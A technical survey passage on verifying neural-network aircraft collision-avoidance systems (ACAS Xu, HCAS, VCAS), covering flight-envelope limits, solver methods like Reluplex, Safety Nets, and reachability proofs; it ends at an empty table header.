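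If the intruder can also turn, the ownship has to allow for the intruder turning the wrong way. Researchers study this as a game between a pursuer and an evader. *An Improved Level Set Method for Reachability Problems in Differential Games* (2021) works through an example in which two vehicles fly at a fixed speed and choose their turn rates. The state consists of their relative position and heading, and the task is to find every starting state from which the pursuer can force a collision. *An Optimal Bearing-Only-Information Strategy for Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020) describes the boundary of such a set as a barrier, which separates the states where the aircraft can keep its distance if it maneuvers well from those where it cannot.

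A proof has to cover the worst behaviour that its limits allow, including an intruder that pursues the ownship. This is pessimistic, because real intruders are seldom trying to collide, but one with enough speed and turning ability can chase the ownship into an NMAC. The limits must therefore cover the intruder as well. The ownship's limits are safer to rely on, because its flight controls can enforce them, while nobody on board can make the intruder keep to its limits.

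### Where the limits come from

The aircraft's structure sets the maximum load factor. For large aeroplanes in the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires a positive limit of at least 2.1 + 24,000/(W + 10,000), where W is the maximum take-off weight in pounds. The limit may not be below 2.5 g and need not exceed 3.8 g. The formula gives 2.5 g at 50,000 lb, so heavier aircraft need only meet that minimum. In a level turn, 2.5 g corresponds to 66.4° of bank. According to Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, the structure must bear the limit load without lasting harmful deformation and survive 1.5 times that load. A shield should not plan to use this extra strength, which is reserved for unexpected events such as severe gusts.

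At low speed, the wing stalls before it can reach the structural load limit. Stall speed rises with the square root of the load factor, so the highest load factor available at speed V is (V/V_s)², where V_s is the stall speed in level flight. An aircraft that stalls at 150 ft/s can reach 1.78 g at 200 ft/s and bank to about 56°. At 152 ft/s it can bank only 13°, and its turn radius is about 3,080 ft. To avoid the fixed zone, it would have to start turning 1,820 ft away, farther out than an aircraft flying at 200 ft/s with 30° of bank. The proof therefore needs a minimum speed as well as a maximum, because a lower speed is not always safer.

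An aircraft has its highest turn rate and smallest turn radius at its corner speed, where the stall and structural limits meet, but it may not be able to sustain that turn (Virginia Tech, *Turning Flight*). The source gives the example of a 10,000 lb aircraft with a 6 g limit and 5,000 lb of thrust. Based on its lift and drag figures, drag in the tightest turn would be about 6,480 lb, which is more than the thrust, so the aircraft would slow down. A shield whose backup manoeuvre is a continuous level turn therefore has to use a bank angle that the engines can sustain. Rogers (2001) also treats stall speed and available power as the two limits on a steady turn.

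Aerodynamic loads and the risk of losing control set an aircraft's maximum speed. Modern airliners with electronic controls also have flight-envelope protection, software that keeps the aircraft within chosen limits even if the pilot or autopilot commands more. Because the ordinary rules do not fully cover these functions, the FAA writes special conditions for individual aircraft types. The FAA's *Special Conditions* for the Airbus A350-900 list the protected quantities as angle of attack (the wing's angle to the airflow), load factor, bank, pitch and speed. The FAA's *Special Conditions* on high-speed limiting cover flight beyond the A350's maximum operating speed. At low speed, the FAA's *Special Conditions* for the A321neo XLR cover a system that advances the throttles automatically when the angle of attack reaches a set value.

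Attitude limits come more from the manufacturer than from a general rule. In special conditions for Bombardier's CSeries airliners, the FAA notes that the regulations for large aeroplanes do not specifically address fixed attitude limits. Bombardier proposed to stop the aircraft from rolling beyond 65° either way. A level turn at 65° produces 2.37 g, just below the 2.5 g that the structure must at least be designed to withstand. In one set of special conditions on load-factor limiters, the FAA neither requires a limiter nor caps the load factor it may allow.

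Envelope protection makes a shield's safety proof more credible, because the aircraft enforces the assumed limit. It can also invalidate a proof that assumes more control than the protection allows. The FAA warns that protection functions can restrict manoeuvrability as well as prevent dangerous states. If a shield's backup manoeuvre requires 70° of bank and the flight controls limit bank to 65°, the aircraft will turn less tightly than the proof assumes. The shield has to use whichever limit is most restrictive at that moment, whether it comes from the structure, the stall, the engines or the software.

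Sensor range limits the time available to avoid a collision. DO-386 is the US industry standard for ACAS Xu. Christensen and colleagues report that it requires surveillance out to 14 nautical miles for head-on traffic and allows for closing speeds of up to 1,200 kn. At that speed, two aircraft would meet 42 seconds after detection at 14 nautical miles. Moving 500 ft sideways at 30° of bank takes about 15 seconds, including a three-second roll and a five-second pilot delay. That leaves 27 seconds for the tracker to settle and for the intruder to change course. The system updates its advisory about once a second, and the two aircraft can get 2,025 ft closer between updates.

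Limits on pilot response cover both how soon and how hard the pilot manoeuvres. In VCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer assume that a pilot who receives a climb advisory accelerates upwards at between 8.33 and 16.2 ft/s², a load factor of about 1.26 to 1.5 g, until reaching the required climb rate. From level flight, the gentlest response reaches 1,500 ft/min in three seconds and gains 100 ft in about 5.5 seconds. A five-second delay before responding would nearly double the time needed to gain 100 ft. A proof that assumed only the strongest response would not cover a pilot who pulled up gently.

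### The standards' envelope and the research models

Engineers collect these limits in an operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Christensen and colleagues define it for HCAS and VCAS using the ranges of the network's inputs. They mention a broader approach that includes weather, time of day and the pilot's reaction time, but treat it as equivalent for their purposes. The two are equivalent for checking whether a network matches its table, but the input ranges are not enough for a closed-loop check, which follows the network and the aircraft through an encounter. Whether an advisory works depends on roll rate, load factor and pilot delay, which are not inputs to either system.

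Even the input ranges fall well short of the standards. Christensen and colleagues compared them in detail:

| Quantity | Research model | DO-385 or DO-386 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each aircraft | HCAS: 200 ft/s (118 kn) only | 0 to 600 kn |
| Head-on closing speed | HCAS: about 400 ft/s (237 kn) | Up to 1,200 kn |
| Range | HCAS: up to 56,000 ft | Up to about 85,000 ft |
| Relative heading and bearing | HCAS: full circle | Full circle |
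| Horizontal advisories | HCAS: weak or strong turn, left or right | Turn towards a target track, with reversals |
| Vertical rate of each aircraft | VCAS: up to 6,000 ft/min | Up to 10,000 ft/min |
| Relative altitude | VCAS: up to 8,000 ft | Up to 10,000 ft for surveillance |
| Time to closest approach | VCAS: up to 40 s | Up to about 60 s |

The largest gap is in speed. HCAS models only 200 ft/s, which is below the normal approach speed of most airliners, while the standard covers everything from hovering to fast jet flight. The strong turns in HCAS allow rates of up to 4° per second, which takes 23° of bank at the modeled speed. At 600 kn, the same turn rate would take 65.5° of bank and 2.4 g. That bank angle is slightly beyond the CSeries roll limit, and the load is close to the minimum that a large airliner's structure must be designed to withstand. Engineers cannot simply use higher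 speeds in the existing model, because some of its turns would become impractical or impossible.

The published versions of HCAS also use different speeds. In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer fixed the ownship at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s, but the later software release that Christensen and colleagues used sets both to 200 ft/s. Julian and Kochenderfer could not complete their proof when the speeds were equal, so their 2019 result does not apply to the later release.

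The optimisation that produced the HCAS table also limits the intruder's turns to 1° per second, a rate that needs only about 6° of bank. Pilots routinely turn at 3° per second, so this limit excludes ordinary turns as well as aggressive manoeuvres.

VCAS comes closer to its standard, and its limits are consistent with each other. Two aircraft with opposite vertical rates of 6,000 ft/min close vertically at 200 ft/s and cover 8,000 ft in 40 seconds, which match the model's altitude and time limits. At the standard's 10,000 ft/min each, they would cover more than 13,000 ft in the same time. Extending the range of vertical rates would therefore mean extending the altitude range too, or accepting less warning. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) bases its networks on VCAS and keeps the same narrow range of vertical rates.

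The standards do not cover every physically possible encounter. Christensen and colleagues report that the standards' writers expect traffic approaching from the side to close at no more than 566 kn. Two aircraft each flying at 600 kn on a collision course at right angles would close at about 850 kn. The 566 kn figure is a reasonable basis for designing equipment, but anyone who uses it in a proof should state it as an assumption.

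### Choosing between wide and narrow limits

Wider limits greatly increase the number of grid states. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid covering the full ACAS Xu envelope would have about 1.2 billion states for each network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. For ACAS Xa, the grid would have about 130 million, compared with about 4 million in VCAS. Speed accounts for much of the increase in the horizontal case (ACAS Xu), because the grid must combine every ownship speed with every intruder speed.

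Computing power may not be the main obstacle to checking more speeds. Julian and Kochenderfer needed 227 processor-hours to find which advisories the HCAS networks could give in each part of their model, for one pair of speeds. Varying each aircraft's speed from zero to 600 kn in steps of 50 ft/s would give about 440 pairs. At 227 hours per pair, checking them would take about 100,000 processor-hours, or roughly four days on 1,000 processors. However, this would cover only the chosen speeds. A proof that also covers the speeds in between has to treat each step as a range, which makes its predictions of where the aircraft could go less precise. Engineers would also need networks that work at those speeds.

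Widening the limits may also make the safety claim false. The ACAS X optimisation can allow a very rare collision in exchange for fewer unnecessary alerts, whereas a proof must rule out every collision. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore assumed more restricted motion in their proofs than in the optimisation. In the basic HCAS proof, the intruder flies straight and the ownship follows each turn advisory at one exact rate. For VCAS, with the intruder in level flight, they considered ownship vertical rates of only up to 2,500 ft/min, although the table covers rates up to 6,000 ft/min.

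Narrow limits on the ownship are acceptable if its controls keep it within them. A small uncrewed aircraft that cruises at one speed does not need a proof for 600 kn, and its flight controls can hold it to the assumed bank and load factor. The intruder, however, may be any aircraft that uses the airspace, so engineers should set its limits from the traffic the ownship will actually meet. HCAS restricts both aircraft severely, so even a correct proof about it gives little assurance about mixed traffic.

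## Checking the network's answers within the limits

Once engineers have set the limits, they can check whether the network gives acceptable answers everywhere inside them. The simplest way is an open-loop check, in which they examine one input and output at a time and leave out the aircraft's motion. Engineers specify a lower and an upper bound for each input, which together define a box, and a requirement for the output. A program called a solver, or verifier, then searches the box for an input that breaks the requirement. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample, a specific encounter that engineers can replay and study. If it proves that there is none, the requirement holds at every point in the box, including those that no test would have tried. The solver may also run out of time before it does either.

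### Ten properties of the early ACAS Xu networks

Before 2017, solvers built to verify neural networks could handle only networks with a single layer of 10 to 20 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver of the same name and applied it to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, each with 300 units in six layers. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes the range, bearing, relative heading and the two aircraft's speeds as inputs and returns a score for each of the five advisories. The lowest score marks the best advisory, whereas in HCAS and VCAS the highest score does.

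The network's units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise.

The researchers wrote ten properties for the networks to satisfy. Property 3 covers an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship:

```
Range               1,500 to 1,800 ft
Bearing             -0.06 to 0.06 rad  (within 3.4° of straight ahead)
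Relative heading    3.10 rad or more   (within 2.4° of head-on)
Ownship speed       980 ft/s or more
Intruder speed      960 ft/s or more
Required output     "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score
```

Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks the researchers checked it on, taking about 11 minutes each. The proof rules out an absurd answer, but the required answer would still come too late to help. At these speeds the aircraft close at more than 1,900 ft/s and would meet in less than a second. Even if the ownship immediately began turning at 3° per second, it would move only about 22 ft sideways in that time. Julian and Kochenderfer describe properties of this kind as "only sanity checks".

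| Property | Required answer | Range (ft) | Ownship speed; intruder speed (ft/s) | Span of relative heading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score for "clear of conflict" below a set threshold | 55,948 or more | 1,145 or more; 60 or less | Full circle | Proved for 41 networks; 4 timed out |
| 2 | "Clear of conflict" not the worst advisory | 55,948 or more | 1,145 or more; 60 or less | Full circle | Proved for 1 network; false for 35 |
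| 3 | Not "clear of conflict" (intruder ahead, approaching) | 1,500–1,800 | 980 or more; 960 or more | 2.4° | Proved for 42 networks |
| 4 | Not "clear of conflict" (slower intruder ahead, flying the same way) | 1,500–1,800 | 1,000 or more; 700–800 | One exact value | Proved for 42 networks |
| 5 | "Strong right" | 250–400 | 100–400; 0–400 | 0.3° | Proved for 1 network |
| 6 | "Clear of conflict" | 12,000–62,000 | 100–1,200; 0–1,200 | 0.3° | Proved for 1 network |
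| 7 | No strong turn | 0–60,760 | 100–1,200; 0–1,200 | Full circle | Timed out |
| 8 | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 0–60,760 | 600–1,200; 600–1,200 | 11.5° | False for 1 network |
| 9 | "Strong left" | 2,000–7,000 | 100–150; 0–150 | 0.6° | Proved for 1 network |
| 10 | "Clear of conflict" | 36,000–60,760 | 900–1,200; 600–1,200 | 0.6° | Proved for 1 network |

The limits in the table are often much narrower than the researchers' descriptions of the properties. The researchers describe property 6 as showing that the network advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is sufficiently far away, but the proof covers less than a thousandth of the possible relative headings, though it does cover a wide range of speeds. Property 5 concerns an intruder 250 to 400 ft away with no vertical separation left, so the two aircraft are inside the NMAC distance before the network issues an advisory.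 Like HCAS, these networks have no inputs for attitude, so the proofs do not show that the aircraft can fly the advised turn.

Someone also has to judge whether each counterexample shows an error in the network or in the requirement. Property 2 was false for 35 of the 36 networks, but the researchers accepted this because they had written the wrong requirement. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, in which the network's output did not match the score table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

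Reluplex can also check whether a small change in the inputs, such as a sensor error, could change the advisory. For one encounter, it proved that the advisory stayed the same when no input moved by more than 0.025 on the study's scale, but it found a change of advisory within 0.05. Such a change may be correct, because every set of advisories has boundaries where the best choice switches, and the encounter may be close to one. Checking all encounters at once requires two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of units, and the researchers managed it only for small networks.

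### Bounding and splitting

A network with one input and two units is enough to show how a solver works:

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each quantity could have:

x + 1 lies in [0, 2], so ReLU(x + 1) lies in [0, 2]

x lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]

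y lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2]

This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement. For y to reach 2, the first unit would have to output 2 and the second would have to output 0. The first happens only at x = 1 and the second only when x is zero or less, so they can't happen together. Interval arithmetic still allows this combination because it treats the two units as independent.

The solver can get a tighter answer by splitting the problem according to whether each unit is active. The bounds already show that x + 1 is never negative, so the first unit needs no split. The second could be active or inactive, which gives two cases:

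x ≤ 0: y = (x + 1) − 0 = x + 1, which lies in [0, 1]

x ≥ 0: y = (x + 1) − x = 1

The true range of y is therefore [0, 1], and the requirement holds. Within each case the network is a linear formula, so the solver can cancel x exactly. If it used plain intervals in the second case, it would still get [0, 2].

The computing time grows because each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 20 undecided units can produce about a million. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

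Reluplex avoids most splits by postponing them. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear equations and inequalities. It uses separate variables for each unit's input and output, whose values may temporarily be inconsistent. It repairs these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a unit only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the bounds, which can make splitting other units unnecessary. Katz, Barrett and colleagues often found that they needed to split only about 10% of the units. Reluplex answered each of eight simpler questions within 93 seconds, while the best general-purpose solver answered only three within the four-hour limit. Proving property 1 across 41 networks still took 110 hours and 1.5 million splits.

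A solver can also split the inputs. If it cuts the range from 0 to 1 in half, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1.5 in each half, which is enough to prove the requirement. This approach suits collision-avoidance networks because they have few inputs, but the number of boxes still grows quickly. Cutting each of five inputs into ten pieces produces 100,000 boxes. Verification time therefore depends on how wide the speed and heading limits are. Property 7, which covers nearly the whole input range, timed out, while property 3, which covers a narrow box, took minutes.

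Newer solvers get better bounds before they split anything, by enclosing each undecided unit between straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, and any slope α from 0 to 1:

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

Substituting these lines into the formula for y gives

(x + 1)/2 ≤ y ≤ 1 + (1 − α)x

The lower bound is never below 0 and the upper bound is never above 2 − α. Choosing α = 1 gives the exact range, [0, 1], without any splits. In a large network, no choice of lines is exact everywhere, so the solver still has to split some units. But it can discard many cases much earlier.

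### What current verifiers can do

Researchers compare these programs in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 25 sets of problems, run on rented computers of equal cost. α,β-CROWN won. It propagates straight-line bounds through the network on a graphics processor, adjusts the lines to tighten the bounds, and splits the problem into smaller cases where necessary. NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third.

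The Reluplex properties are one of the competition's problem sets, and all seven tools entered it. The organisers check properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. Each tool has 116 seconds per problem, so the whole set fits into six hours. Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours for each network it proved on property 1. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, which is now small for the competition, where the largest network has 138 million. However, size is only a rough guide to difficulty. One set consists of existing networks, including ACAS Xu, rewritten to compute the same function but leave more units undecided, which makes the proof harder.

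A faster verifier is useful only if engineers can trust its proofs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so when tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must produce a working counterexample. A false proof can go unnoticed if no tool finds the counterexample.

Two sets of test problems directly check whether a verifier's answers are correct. SoundnessBench contains networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so if a verifier reports a proof for one of them, it probably has a bug. The other set turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks.

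Some tools in the competition do not aim for a mathematical proof on every problem. SobolBox, which came last, samples the box, and its developer describes a finding of no violation as high-confidence but unsound. NNV, which came fifth, has one method for large networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Because DO-333 accepts only sound methods, a manufacturer would have to show which of a tool's methods produced each result.

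Large networks with wide input limits remain difficult to check. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues cited a comparison of methods for collision avoidance which found that no existing tool was both scalable and complete (always able to reach an answer given enough time).

### Proofs and rounded arithmetic

The calculations so far assume exact numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which is common for neural networks, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216 because the format has no room for the last digit. The order of operations therefore matters:

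(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Rounding affects the verifier first. Reluplex uses rounded numbers because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps of the simplex method and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this raises confidence but "does not guarantee soundness". They suggest replaying the solution in exact arithmetic, or producing a proof that a separate program can check.

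The aircraft's computer also rounds its calculations. A verifier may prove that "strong left" has the best score in exact arithmetic, but rounding on board could put a nearly equal advisory ahead of it. Near-ties are common in collision-avoidance networks, especially where the best advisory changes. A different processor or compiler may also add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounded result.

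A verifier can account for its own rounding error by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say their tool maintains floating-point soundness. For the result to hold on the aircraft as well, the analysis has to match the on-board program's precision and order of operations, or allow for the largest error that differences in either could cause. Engineers could, for example, require the right advisory's score to beat the others by more than that error. Some inputs near the boundaries would then fail the check even though the network's answer is right, and the system would need another way to handle them.

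### Storing corrections for the network's mistakes

Proving ten properties leaves most of the network's behaviour unchecked. A much stricter requirement is that the network give the same advisory as the original table for every input. No network meets this requirement completely, so a Safety Net stores corrections for the inputs where the network fails. The table serves as the specification, so there is no need to write a long list of separate properties.

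Damour, De Grancey and colleagues introduced the design in *Towards certification of a reduced footprint ACAS-Xu system* (2021), which Christensen and colleagues summarise. Damour's team cut the input space into boxes along the table's grid lines. For each box, they used DeepPoly, a fast bounding tool, to find which advisories the network could give anywhere inside, then compared these with the table's. If DeepPoly was inconclusive for a box, they tried two other solvers, Reluplex and Planet. Any box they still could not confirm went into the store of corrections. The networks in their two best designs agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%, and the corrections took up only 162 kB and 39 kB.

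These proofs cover every range, bearing and relative heading within the boxes, including values between the grid lines, but only one speed for each aircraft. The researchers fixed the ownship at 438 ft/s (260 kn) and the intruder at 414 ft/s (245 kn), so the proofs do not cover an intruder at 415 ft/s. They also considered only encounters with no vertical separation. Under those conditions, they had 304,000 boxes to check. Covering the standards' full speed range in steps of 50 ft/s would take about 134 million.

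Christensen and colleagues (2026) use a simpler check in their open-source version for HCAS and VCAS. They compare the network's advisory with the table's at every grid point, which needs no bounds or splitting. At the speed they measured on a workstation, computing the network's advisories for all 36.5 million VCAS points would take about half an hour. If engineers repeat the comparison on the aircraft's computer, it also covers the rounding problem, because it uses the advisories that computer produces.

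The networks only have to memorise a finite list, and every input that reaches the network in a Safety Net is already on that list. The researchers therefore trained and tested the networks on the same points, which would be a serious mistake in most machine learning because it hides poor performance on new inputs. A poor network is still acceptable, but it needs a larger store of corrections.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
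|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network matches the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Points that need a correction | About 7,500 | About 814,000 |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

These are percentages of grid points, and aircraft do not visit all grid points equally often. The grid is also finer where the aircraft are close together. A network that is wrong at 2.23% of VCAS points could therefore be wrong more or less often in flight.

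Christensen and colleagues report size reductions of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS, but these are less impressive than they look because the baseline is the 4 GiB needed for a much larger ACAS X table. They acknowledge that a full-scale version of their prototypes would be considerably bigger. As with VCAS, a plain list of the best advisories for HCAS would be smaller than the prototype. It would take about 2 MiB, which is less than the networks alone.

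### What "100% correct" covers

Christensen and colleagues state that their Safety Nets guarantee "100% correct outputs across the entire discretized input space". This is true in the sense that the system gives the same advisory as the table at every grid point. But in flight the aircraft are almost never exactly at a grid point, so the system rounds each measured state to the nearest one.

The rounding can be large compared with the distances that define an NMAC. HCAS has a grid value every 9° of bearing, so rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5°. For an intruder 9,000 ft away, that shifts its apparent position by about 700 ft, more than the 500 ft horizontal limit. In VCAS, the grid values for vertical rates between 35 and 50 ft/s are 5 ft/s apart. Rounding by half a step, or 2.5 ft/s, changes the predicted altitude by 100 ft over 40 seconds, which equals the vertical limit. These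 errors do not persist unchanged until the closest approach, because new measurements arrive every second and the rounding becomes finer as the aircraft approach each other. They can still delay an advisory or change its direction.

The direction of rounding also matters. For HCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer round τ down to the next stored value, so the system acts as if the aircraft will lose vertical separation sooner than they will. Rounding to the nearest value can have the opposite effect. For example, a true value of 51 seconds becomes 60, because HCAS stores no value between 40 and 60.

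Speed is the extreme case because HCAS stores only one value for it, 200 ft/s. It would treat an intruder flying at 400 ft/s as if it were flying at 200 ft/s, unless another part of the system rejected the input. The guarantee would still hold at the grid point, but the advisory would be for an encounter with a slower intruder.

Sources disagree about how the original table handles states between grid points, which determines whether rounding makes the Safety Net differ from it. Christensen and colleagues say that the original systems interpolate, blending the scores of neighbouring points. Julian and Kochenderfer say that the VCAS table uses the nearest point, and Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues say the same of the early ACAS Xu table in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*. If the table uses the nearest point, a Safety Net that rounds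 in the same way will match it everywhere, and Christensen and colleagues could make a stronger claim than they do. If the table interpolates, the two can give different advisories between grid points.

In either case, a Safety Net that rounds its inputs never uses the network between grid points. It therefore loses the smoothing that the researchers who first compressed the ACAS Xu table credited for their network's good results in simulation.

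Christensen and colleagues also train their final networks to pick the best advisory rather than to reproduce all the scores. At a grid point this makes no difference. But it leaves nothing to average when the tracker supplies several possible states. Suppose the tracker gives a 60% weight to state 1 and 40% to state 2, and higher scores are better:

| | Score in state 1 | Score in state 2 | Weighted average |
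|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Turn right | 9 | 8 | 8.6 |

Turning right is the better choice because it works well in both states. A system that stored only the best advisory for each state would weight "left" at 60% and "right" at 40%, and would probably turn left. It could match the table at every grid point and still choose differently from ACAS X in flight.

Matching the table also does not show that the table is safe. If the table gives a bad advisory at some grid point, the Safety Net will give the same one. The table assumes that the aircraft can fly the turn. At the 438 ft/s used in the 2021 study, a strong turn needs about 35° of bank, and comparing the network with the table does not show whether the aircraft can reach that bank in time.

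A network can also be safe without matching the table. The VCAS networks in Julian and Kochenderfer's safety proof did not always give the table's advisory, but the proof followed whole encounters instead of comparing single answers. Engineers can analyse a table similarly. Earlier work cited by Katz, Barrett and colleagues examined an ACAS X table directly to find the regions where following its advisories cannot lead to a collision. A Safety Net needs such an analysis before agreement with the table can count as evidence of safety.

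## Checking the network and the aircraft together

A collision-avoidance network gives a new advisory every second, so the outcome of an encounter depends on the series of advisories and how the aircraft responds to each one. Suppose an intruder is ten seconds away at the ownship's altitude. Climbing and descending would both work, so an open-loop check could accept either advisory. If the ownship accelerates upwards at 12.2 ft/s² until it is climbing at 1,500 ft/min, it will be 224 ft higher after ten seconds. If the network instead switches between "climb" and "descend" every second, the ownship will be only 61 ft higher, within the 100 ft vertical limit of an NMAC. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues list this cumulative effect of many decisions among the main obstacles to verification.

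A closed-loop check has to cover every sequence of advisories and every motion that could follow. The usual method is reachability analysis, which computes all the states the two aircraft could reach and checks whether any is an NMAC.

### Following every possible encounter

Julian and Kochenderfer used reachability analysis in their 2019 proofs for HCAS and VCAS. They divided the possible states into small boxes, or cells, and ran the following procedure:

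1. Mark every cell in which an encounter could begin.
2. For each marked cell, use a neural network verifier to find every advisory that the network could give anywhere inside it.
3. For each of those advisories, calculate bounds on where the aircraft could be one second later.
4. Mark every cell that those bounds touch. These cells form the new reachable set.
5. If the set includes an NMAC, stop, because the proof has failed. If it is the same as the set one second earlier, stop, because the system is safe for all time. Otherwise, return to step 2.

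A repeated set is enough for a proof about all future time because the same set always has the same successors.

For VCAS with an intruder in level flight, the motion in step 3 is simple. If h is the intruder's height above the ownship, v the ownship's vertical rate and a its vertical acceleration, then one second later

h′ = h − v − a/2

v′ = v + a

Suppose a cell covers h from 200 to 210 ft and v from 0 to 2 ft/s, the network advises a descent, and the pilot accelerates downwards at 12.2 ft/s². After one second, h is between 204.1 and 216.1 ft, and the ownship is descending at 10.2 to 12.2 ft/s. If all cells are the same size, these ranges overlap four of them, so the next step starts from all four. Together they cover h from 200 to 220 ft and descent rates from 10 to 14 ft/s.

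The true set of possible states has changed shape but is no larger than before, while the marked set is four times as large. This over-approximation includes every state the aircraft could reach, so a proof of safety is valid. But it also includes states the aircraft could not reach, and if one of those leads to an NMAC, the result is a false alarm.

The network's advisories also cause false alarms. If a cell lies across the boundary between "climb" and "descend", the method allows either advisory anywhere in the cell. It may then find a path on which the advisory keeps reversing, even if no real encounter would follow it. Smaller cells reduce both kinds of error, but halving every side of a three-dimensional cell produces eight times as many. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore used fine cells near the intruder's altitude and coarser ones elsewhere.

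### What the 2019 proofs established

The VCAS analysis used 653,600 cells. Finding the possible advisories took 5.54 processor-hours and 52.5 million queries to a verifier called ReluVal. Julian and Kochenderfer first assumed that the pilot followed each advisory at one exact acceleration. They then allowed accelerations within δ of that value and increased δ until the proof failed.

| δ (ft/s²) | Acceleration after "climb" (ft/s²) | Acceleration during "clear of conflict" (ft/s²) | Smallest vertical separation when horizontal separation is lost | Proved safe |
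|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 | −3 to 3 | 390 ft | Yes |
| 2 | 10.2 to 14.2 | −5 to 5 | 215 ft | Yes |
| 4 | 8.2 to 16.2 | −7 to 7 | 113 ft | Yes |
| 5 | 7.2 to 17.2 | −8 to 8 | 101 ft | Yes |
| 6 | 6.2 to 18.2 | −9 to 9 | 12 ft | No |

The proof at δ = 4 covers every response to a climb or descent advisory that the designers assumed when they optimised the table, but not everything the pilot might do before the advisory. The optimisation allows accelerations of up to 10.7 ft/s² either way during "clear of conflict", while the widest successful proof allows 8 ft/s². The failed proof at δ = 6 does not show that the networks are unsafe, because the NMAC could be a false alarm.

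A late pilot response causes more trouble than a gentle one. With a delay of three seconds, the analysis found many reachable NMACs even at δ = 0. If the intruder is just above, the network advises a descent, but the pilot may still be following an earlier advisory to climb. The ownship then passes through the intruder's altitude, and the network reverses to "climb". By the time the pilot responds to one advisory, the network may have changed it again. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that keeps the previous advisory in place whenever the network would reverse a second time. With this rule, they proved the system safe despite the delay.

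The HCAS analysis was much larger, with 74.1 million cells and 14.8 billion queries. The equations of motion gave very loose bounds when the researchers described the intruder's position by range and bearing, so they trained networks that use its distances ahead and to the side as inputs instead. With the ownship fixed at 200 ft/s, the intruder fixed at 185 ft/s, and no variation in the turn rates, they proved that the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 ft apart.

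That margin disappeared when they relaxed the turn rates only slightly. They then recomputed the table with a lower penalty for alerting and trained new networks on it. These networks alert more often, and the proof succeeded with turn rates that varied by up to 0.2° per second. At that rate, the intruder banks about 1° and takes half an hour to fly a full circle. The proof therefore holds for an intruder flying nearly straight but gives little assurance about ordinary traffic, which routinely turns 15 times as fast.

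### Searching backwards from a collision

The HCAS proof covered one speed for each aircraft. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to cover the full speed range of the 45 early ACAS Xu networks, which the Reluplex researchers had tested with ten open-loop properties. The ownship could fly at 100 to 1,200 ft/s and the intruder at up to 1,200 ft/s.

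They worked backwards from the collisions, so they could ignore the many encounters that never come close to one. They divided the NMAC states into 1,267,200 parts by position, both speeds, the ownship's heading, the previous advisory, and whether the aircraft were at the same altitude or converging vertically. For each part, they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. This is possible because, for a known turn rate, one second of motion is a linear transformation that can be reversed.

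They then ran the network on those earlier states to see whether it would have given the advisory that leads to the collision. They discarded the states where it would not, and went back another second from the rest. A path that reached a range of more than 60,760 ft, where the system is not yet active, was a complete encounter ending in an NMAC. If every path ended before reaching that range, the system was safe.

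Bak and Tran rounded, or quantised, the network's inputs to avoid analysing its internal calculations. In their first attempt, they rounded positions to steps of 500 ft, speeds to 100 ft/s and headings to 1.5°. States that round to the same values get the same advisory, so running the network once is enough to check them all. This works for a network of any size or design, but a proof applies to the aircraft only if it rounds its inputs in the same way.

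Counterexamples do not have this limitation. Whenever the search found an unsafe encounter in the rounded system, the researchers replayed it with the original networks. If the aircraft avoided each other in the replay, the researchers halved the rounding steps and searched again. They usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors.

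| Unsafe encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Duration | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
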